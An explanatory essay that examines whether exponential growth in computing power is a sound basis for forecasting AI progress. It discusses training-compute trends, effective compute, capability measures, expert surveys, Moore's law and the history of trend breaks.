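# Is exponential growth in computing power a sound basis for forecasting AI?

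## What computing power means and how its growth is measured

Compute-based forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from growth in the computing power, or compute, used to build and run AI systems. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the task into predicting how much compute will be available at a given time and predicting how that compute will turn into capabilities. They consider the first easier because compute has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for a decade or longer.

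The historical record of compute growth is not enough to forecast AI's effects on society. The growth has to continue, extra compute has to make AI systems more capable, and offices, laboratories and governments have to adopt those systems. The record also needs careful reading, because writers use "compute growth" for at least four quantities, which grow at rates from about 1.5× to 5× a year.

### Operations, chips and training runs

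The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip calculates, just as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. The model's training compute is the total number of calculations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed for 58 days, would do about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was about that size, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases on AI models, chips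 and data centers. The run produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Real chips fall short of their top speed, so a real run of that size needs more chips or more days.

Chips also differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) estimates that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

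These figures come from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Accounting for these factors can change the estimated growth rate. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated that capacity for agentic inference (running a finished model through long tasks of many steps) had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for plain computing capacity.

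### Growth rates and the log plot

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. People state the same growth rate in three ways: as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If the factor per year is g, then:

- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀(g)
- doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ log₁₀(g), or about 3.61 ÷ log₁₀(g)

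A quantity that grows 5× a year gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀(5) is 0.70) and doubles every 5.2 months. One that grows 10× a year gains exactly one order of magnitude a year and doubles every 3.6 months.

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. If one factor grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and another by 0.5, their product grows by 0.7. Orders of magnitude also suit a log plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Steady exponential growth appears there as a straight line whose slope is the number of orders of magnitude per year. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth rate has changed.

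According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models, the largest text-trained models of their day, has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000. These figures are consistent with each other. Growth of 5× a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold rise, or four orders of magnitude, takes about 5.7 years.

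Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for the same trend. Over five years, growth compounds to a factor of about 1,000 at 4× a year and nearly 7,800 at 6× a year.

### Four quantities behind "compute growth"

Price-performance is the amount of computing capacity that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 had cost in 2016, yet performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. To measure the current trend, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The result has risen 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, though in spurts as buyers moved to each new generation of chips. Nvidia's relatively high profit margins pull this average down. The best chip in the data, Google's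 TPU v6e, offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and not at a market price.

Spending can mean the cost of one training run or everything a company pays for compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Amortizing spreads the price of the chips over their working life and charges each run only for its share. They found that chips and staff were the largest expenses, while energy made up only 2–6% of the cost. Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year but gives no start year. Company budgets also cover experiments and running models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest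 work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

The compute stock is the combined capacity of all AI chips in use at a given time. The dashboard instead tracks the flow of new chips, measured as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Stock and flow can grow at different rates for years. Suppose that sales in four successive years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, so that sales grow 6× at first and 2.5× a year after that. The running totals are 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so the stock grows 7×, then 3.1×, then 2.7×, slowing later than sales do. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed compute grew 2.7×. Its data leave out the retirement of old chips, but this omission matters little while most of the stock is only a year or two old.

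Most forecasts of AI capability start from training compute, the total FLOP used to train a single model. It can grow faster than the world's stock of computing power only if the largest runs use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the growth in training compute since 2018 has probably come mainly from using more chips in each training cluster, with longer runs and faster chips also contributing.

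The rates below are from Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026, except the rate for the stock, which is a separate Epoch AI estimate for 2025. The last column is multiplication, not a prediction.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Period | Five years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | since 2023 | 7× |
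| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | since 2024 | 98× |
| Compute stock | about 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 2025 | 243× |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months | not stated | 525× |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | since 2020 | 3,125× |

A forecaster who takes the wrong row can therefore be out by a factor of several hundred within five years.

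The rows are related because a training run's compute is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. The growth rates of spending and price-performance should therefore multiply to give the growth rate of training compute, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the 5× that Epoch AI measures directly. The figures are not strictly comparable, though, because the price-performance trend begins in 2023 and the training compute trend in 2020, and the price-performance figure averages over every chip on the market, including many that no frontier developer trains on. With the older estimate of 2.4× for cost, the product would be only 3.6×.

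On current figures, training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude each year. Better chips account for about 0.17 of that, or roughly a quarter, although popular accounts often attribute the growth to Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips. Most of the rest comes from higher spending.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also make algorithmic progress by finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer calculations. If a new method reaches a given test score with a third of the FLOP, a fixed amount of compute can achieve what previously took three times as much. For example, Genewein and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, has since fallen by about 3× a year.

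Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate its annual growth by multiplying 1.5× for price-performance, 2.5× for investment in hardware and 3× for algorithms. They round the result, 11.25×, down to 10×, or one order of magnitude a year, and caution that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller. Their 2.5× is growth in spending, and only by coincidence does it equal Epoch AI's 2.5×, which is growth in the computing power of chips sold.

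The estimated growth in effective compute also depends on which measure of physical compute is multiplied by the algorithmic gains. Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year for training compute, combined with the same 3× for algorithms, gives 15× a year. Over a decade, growth of 15× a year yields almost 60 times as much effective compute as growth of 10×. Anyone with the right records can count FLOP, but effective compute must always be inferred, because the compute saved by a better method depends on the task and score that researchers choose for the comparison.

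### Yardsticks for capability

Compute is an input, and a forecast of capability needs a measure of the output. Two recur in the debate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them, so the scale can still measure progress after models have mastered the older tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Trends in ECI are therefore measured in points per year and should be plotted on a linear axis. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

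The time horizon comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR estimates it from 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, which limits the measure's use for the newest models. Unlike ECI, the time horizon grows exponentially and suits a log plot. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

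### Slowdown, acceleration and discontinuity

A trend can depart from a straight line on a log plot in three ways that matter to a forecaster. In a slowdown, the growth rate falls and stays lower, so the line becomes less steep. In an acceleration, the growth rate rises and stays higher, so the line becomes steeper. A discontinuity is a one-off jump well above the earlier trend, after which the line continues from the higher level, with or without a change in slope.

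Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows 10× a year until the trend changes at the end of year 2. In the slowdown, growth drops to half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. In the acceleration, it rises to one and a half orders of magnitude a year, or about 32×. In the discontinuity, the quantity jumps tenfold at once and then continues to grow 10× a year.

| | Just after the change, year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
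|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Slowdown | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Discontinuity | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

Growth that has slowed in this sense is often still very fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, so its slope on a log plot fell from 0.78 to 0.40.

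Two measures of AI capability have recently accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. ECI is a linear scale, so its acceleration appears on an ordinary plot as a steeper slope in points per year.

Accelerations and discontinuities are hard to tell apart when measurements are sparse. In the example, both start at 1 and reach 100,000 in year 4, so an observer who measured only at those two points could not tell which had happened. By year 6 they differ tenfold, and the gap keeps widening.

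## The case for basing forecasts on computing power

Researchers can measure compute often and trace it back for decades, which is true of little else in AI. Forecasters have leaned on it for just as long, from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra. Their methods differ, but the strongest version of the argument has five premises:

1. Compute has grown exponentially, at a steady rate, for a long time.
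2. It will keep growing at about that rate over the period of the forecast.
3. More compute makes AI more capable, and forecasters know the relationship well enough to extrapolate it.
4. Every other source of progress is small, or steady enough to treat as part of the trend, or itself dependent on compute.
5. More capable AI brings benefits and disruption.

If all of this is true, a projected compute curve shows when AI will acquire a given ability and roughly when society will feel the effects. The premises about past and continued growth give the amount of compute in a future year. The link between compute and capability gives the abilities that amount would produce, and the premise about other sources of progress implies that nothing else will change the date much. Forecasting the effects also requires an assumption about how long they take to follow the ability, which forecasters often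 leave unstated.

### Why compute should drive capability

The argument that more compute leads to more capable AI relies heavily on the field's history. The best-known account is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can improve a system only by building in knowledge, such as rules about good chess positions. This works for the length of a project, but far more compute soon becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built system, whose progress has leveled off. Sutton named two such methods: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system to data.

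He gave four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

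Sutton chose these cases rather than counting every time researchers applied more compute to a problem. They are also of little use for predicting timing. Go took two decades longer than chess, although both drew on the same falling cost of computation, and Sutton himself wrote that success came once compute was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use." His explanation also covers only the part of today's growth in compute that comes from cheaper computation, and it doesn't guarantee the higher spending behind most of the rest.

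Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling produced AI's recent success but dispute the simplest reading of Sutton, in which search is at the heart of intelligence and more compute produces more intelligence by allowing more search. They argue that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, even with more compute. In their view, breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate how promising a position is without playing it out. Sutton's account allows for this, since he wanted machines to discover good approximations themselves. The point still matters for forecasting, because the price of chips does not determine when someone will find a more efficient method.

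### From a tendency to a growth rate

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year, which puts a rate on the historical tendency. Two of the three factors in their estimate are 1.5× for chips, based on six decades of data, and 2.5× for investment, based on about one decade. Multiplying these gives 3.75×, close to the 4× annual growth in the largest training runs over the past decade, by their figures.

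Adding 3× for algorithms is a bolder step because it counts a separate source of progress as part of the compute trend. The justification is that algorithmic gains have come largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that continues, better methods will arrive at a fairly steady rate, and a forecaster can treat them like additional chips.

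At 10× a year, effective compute grows 1,000× in three years and 10-billion-fold in ten. Ten years of growth would be enough to run more AI instances than there are people on Earth for every instance running today. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of about 6× a year for algorithmic gains, which would raise annual growth in effective compute to 22.5× and multiply the ten-year total by 3,300.

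Proposed routes from human-level AI to superintelligence include scaling up, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Scaling is the only one of these for which forecasters have past data they can use to fit a model. That is a good reason to model scaling first, but it is not evidence that scaling will contribute the most.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues much more confidently that growth will continue. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026), an essay for MIT Technology Review, he wrote that the compute used to train leading models has risen a trillion-fold since 2010, from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10²⁶ FLOP. "Everything else in AI follows from this fact," he added. A trillion-fold rise in 16 years is about 5.6× a year.

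Suleyman argued that several trends together drive the growth in computing power. He was replying to skeptics who keep predicting that AI will hit a wall, citing the slowing of Moore's law, a shortage of data and limits on energy. Nvidia's chips became about seven times faster between 2020 and 2026. The latest high-bandwidth memory supplies them with data three times as fast as the previous generation, and faster connections let hundreds of thousands of chips work as one machine. These gains reinforce each other because chips in older systems spent much of their time idle, waiting for data. A language model that took 167 minutes to train on eight chips in 2020 now takes under four minutes on equivalent modern hardware. Suleyman puts this gain at 50×, compared with about 5× from Moore's law.

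This addresses the worry about Moore's law better than the worries about data and energy. Some of the gain also came from reducing chips' idle time, which can't continue once chips are busy nearly all the time. Suleyman also has a stake in the forecast, because he works for Microsoft, which designs AI chips, and the essay promotes one of them.

The essay's main prediction is another 1,000× in effective compute by the end of 2028. Based on Suleyman's figures, this is plausible for the largest training runs but too high by a factor of about seven for the world's AI computing as a whole. He reports that training compute grows 5× a year and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year. Together these give about 14× a year, or roughly 1,400× between April 2026, when the essay appeared, and December 2028. He also cites a forecast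 that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in three years, or about 2.2× a year. Combined with the same 2.8× gain from better algorithms, that yields only about 140× over the same period.

### Predicting an input and dating an event

Supporters of compute-based forecasting claim that compute is the most predictable single input to AI progress. They also make the much stronger claim that a compute curve is enough to predict when events will happen.

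Genewein and colleagues make a modest claim, allowing that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods written for the research organization RAND. They find "genuine predictive signal" in compute trends, which follow from the economics of hardware, but warn that inputs alone do not determine capability.

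AI researchers' opinions also fit the modest claim better. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The five inputs were cheaper computing, researcher effort, training data, funding and better algorithms. Halving the fall in computing costs had the largest estimated effect, but the estimates for all five were fairly close. Grace and colleagues concluded that this "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing dominates. The evidence is weak, since an unusual number of people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misread the question.

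The strong claim has one real attraction, which a formula makes clear. Suppose an ability requires a certain amount of effective compute. Then:

- years until the ability arrives = log₁₀(compute required ÷ compute available now) ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year

When effective compute grows quickly, a large error in estimating how much an ability requires causes only a small error in the forecast date. If the ability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and growth is 10× a year, it arrives in four years. If that estimate is off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the date moves by only two years, to either two or six years from now.

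An error in the growth rate can shift the forecast by many years. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the same ability arrives in eight years, with a range of four to twelve. If spending and algorithms stopped improving and only the price-performance of chips continued to grow, at 1.49× a year, it would take about 23 years, with a range of 12 to 35. The formula also assumes that an ability requires a definite amount of compute, which is another form of the premise that links compute to capability.

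Some forecasters try to measure how much compute an AI capability requires instead of guessing. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when AI will become an "automated coder," meaning that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's measurements of time horizons to estimate the effective compute this requires, so its predicted date depends on capability data as well as growth in compute.

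In February 2026, Suleyman used the compute trend to make a much bolder forecast. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, and named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. He cited the exponential growth of computing power as evidence. The 18 months end in August 2027. Even if AI can do such tasks by then, full automation also requires firms to reorganize their work around it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

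### Surveys, benchmarks and analogies

A forecaster who does not trust the compute argument can ask experts, extend the trend in test scores, or look for a similar technology in the past.

Surveys of AI researchers go back more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. Grace and colleagues define the term strictly, as machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about machines able to do almost every human task. The most recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals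 in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

| Survey | When asked | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| Grace and colleagues, first survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues, second survey | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, third survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
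| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

Because the definitions differ, only the three surveys by Grace and colleagues are directly comparable. Their median date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the 2019 survey, the combined date of people who had answered before moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Forecasts on open platforms have moved further. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

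The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the chance that this would happen by given years. Respondents put the milestone 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

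Surveys have also missed specific milestones badly. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The miss is evidence against the surveys but not in favor of compute, because a compute forecaster would have needed to know in advance how much compute such a proof requires.

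Extrapolating benchmark scores avoids that problem, because benchmarks measure capability directly. The method can work well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research and development. But benchmarks become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

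People forecasting benchmark scores have often been too cautious. According to CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) expected the top score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to rise from 44% to 57%. It reached 68%, which they had rated extremely unlikely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

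Analogy is the only one of these methods that needs no data on AI. CeSIA suggests taking the average of three to five comparable cases. To estimate how quickly a safe technology becomes dangerous, a forecaster might look at how long it took to put nuclear technology to military use and how fast the gene-editing tool CRISPR spread. The answer depends on which cases the forecaster picks. Sarma and colleagues note that electrification did not raise productivity across American manufacturing until two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Analogies are most useful for predicting the social effects of AI capabilities, which a compute curve can't do.

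No one has fairly compared all these methods for AI, but researchers have tested trend extrapolation against expert forecasts in another field. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) forecast costs for six energy technologies using only the data available at various past dates, then compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Some models extrapolated costs over time, as Moore's law does, while others used Wright's law, which ties falling costs to growing deployment. Overall, the models came closer to the actual costs than the experts did, though nearly every forecast underestimated progress. In a separate review, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) noted that experts are often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside their predicted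 ranges too often. The cost of energy technologies resembles the price-performance of chips, so these results support extrapolating compute, but they don't cover how compute translates into AI capability.

### What compute offers that the alternatives lack

Data on chip price-performance go back six decades, and Suleyman's figures for training compute cover 16 years and twelve orders of magnitude. Records this long let a forecaster see how often the growth rate has changed and by how much, and so judge how far to trust an extrapolation. A benchmark that saturates in two years may provide only a few useful data points.

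Compute also has physical units. A FLOP in 2010 is the same as a FLOP in 2026, whereas the definition of "high-level machine intelligence" varies between surveys. Only physical compute has this advantage, because estimates of effective compute depend partly on benchmark scores and share some of their weaknesses.

Finally, data centers take time to build, and companies announce budgets and order chips in advance, so a forecaster can check a projection for the next year or two against actual commitments. Sarma and colleagues value this investment as evidence because the investors are risking their own money. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because the companies often believe the same forecasts that their spending seems to confirm.

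## How steady the growth has been

Compute has grown exponentially for decades, but its growth rate has changed several times, up and down. These changes matter more to a forecaster than scatter around the trend, because the error from extending the wrong rate grows every year.

### Moore's law and the longer record

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of electronic components on a chip had been doubling every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, to 65,000 components per chip by 1975. The Computer History Museum reports in its timeline entry *1965* that the industry met this projection.

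Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 implied that the number of components per chip rose about 65,000-fold. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes part of this growth to larger chips and much of it to packing components more densely, partly by drawing finer lines. Line widths fell from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone allows 25 times as many components in the same area.

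In 1975 Moore also halved the expected growth rate, to a doubling every two years, after adding newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a factor of 1,024, while doubling every two years gives 32. If the revised rate was right, extending the successful 1965 trend from 1975 to 1985 would have produced a forecast 32 times too high.

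This history does not fit the law's reputation well. Mollick (2006) cites a description of it as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing industry, and considers such praise unwarranted given the law's actual performance. Companies that plan around a forecast also help make it come true, so the industry probably caused some of the later steadiness itself.

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The curve bends upward even on a log plot because, by his estimate, the doubling time fell from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. In a 2007 study that went back to calculation by hand, the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World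 War. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, cite Nordhaus among the evidence that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long spans. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The century-long record is therefore poor evidence for a constant rate of improvement, though it is good evidence that computing keeps getting cheaper.

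Growth in one measure can also stop while growth in a related one continues. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, completing more basic steps per second. Smaller transistors needed less voltage, which kept heat under control as speeds rose. When voltages stopped falling, faster chips would have overheated, so clock speeds stalled at around 3 to 4 billion cycles per second. But transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Extending the trend in transistor counts from 2004 would have given good forecasts for years, but the same method would have failed almost immediately for clock speeds. Software that performs one step at a time gained little from the extra processors, but neural networks gained a great deal because they consist largely of multiplications that many processors can do at once.

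### Chains of S-curves

A common explanation for a long exponential is a chain of S-curves. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off near some ceiling. If a new technology starts improving quickly as the old one levels off, the combined record can look like one exponential. In Kurzweil's account, each kind of computing hardware replaced the previous one in this way.

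A simple formula for an S-curve shows why the end of one is hard to see coming. Suppose performance x approaches a ceiling L according to

x = L × eᵏᵗ ÷ (1 + eᵏᵗ)

where k is the early growth rate and t is time, measured from the midpoint. The pure exponential that matches its early growth is L × eᵏᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives 1 ÷ (1 + eᵏᵗ), which equals 1 − x/L. In other words, the curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. At 10% of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%, which is invisible on a log plot. At half the ceiling the shortfall is a factor of two, and only one more doubling remains.

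AI researchers often know training compute only to within a factor of two or three. If its growth follows an S-curve, compute could be just one doubling below its ceiling before they could distinguish the slowdown from measurement error. The growth rate would have halved by then, but detecting that takes several precise measurements close together.

The main objection to the chain is that analysts can draw it only in hindsight. When one technology's progress flattens, nobody can tell from that whether a successor will arrive, when it will come, or how fast it will improve. Other industries show that a successor is not guaranteed. Farmer and Lafond compare nuclear power with solar panels, both of which emerged in the 1950s. The price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. Coal cost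 about as much in the 2010s as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

Computing has a better record of sustained growth than most fields, and chipmakers have strong financial reasons to look for a new method when the current one runs out. Continued growth in price-performance is therefore a sensible default, but there is no reason to expect the same rate, since each method follows an S-curve with its own slope.

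### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the best-known estimate of the trend in training compute, came out just as the trend was slowing. It estimated the compute used for 15 well-known AI results. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted the arithmetic operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and an assumed usage rate, typically a third. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

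OpenAI found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. Most of the acceleration came from spending more money to run more chips in parallel. OpenAI acknowledged that past trends could not show how long the trend would last, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident" that the growth would stop in the short term.

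The trend then broke almost at once. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, as the researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. If the 2018 trend had continued until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the largest run would have taken about 3×10³¹ FLOP, nearly 70,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

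Later studies disagreed about the new rate:

| Estimate | Systems covered | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | the same, plus seven newer | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| *Transformative AI and Compute* | notable systems | 2012–mid-2021 | 6.2 months | 3.8× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
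| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | the ten largest at any time | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's trend line is too steep because it ends with that system, and Lyzhov's is too flat because it starts there. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 analysis, almost exactly reproduced OpenAI's result for the original period, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time lengthened to 6.2 months only after the researchers added 28 newer systems, just three of which had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

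Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a dataset of 123 milestone systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to Moore's law. It then began doubling about every six months as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off. From late 2015, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models at the time, and compute for these models grew more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues treated them as a separate group, choosing its members by intuition and justifying the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They were not confident in the distinction and warned that the group's apparently slower growth might be noise.

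The acceleration around 2010 is much clearer than the later slowdown, and it produced a larger forecasting error. The old doubling time of 21 months gives about a 100-fold rise from 2010 to 2022, while a doubling time of 5.7 months gives about a 40 million-fold rise. A careful forecaster in 2010 who extended the trend from almost 60 years of fairly regular data would have underestimated the growth by a factor of several hundred thousand.

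Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with about three times as much data. Among notable models (those that were highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used), training compute had grown 4.1× a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. A straight line on a log plot fit these models about as well as any alternative. But growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed to 4.2× a year in about 2018, though the slowdown could have come anytime between late 2016 and the middle of 2019.

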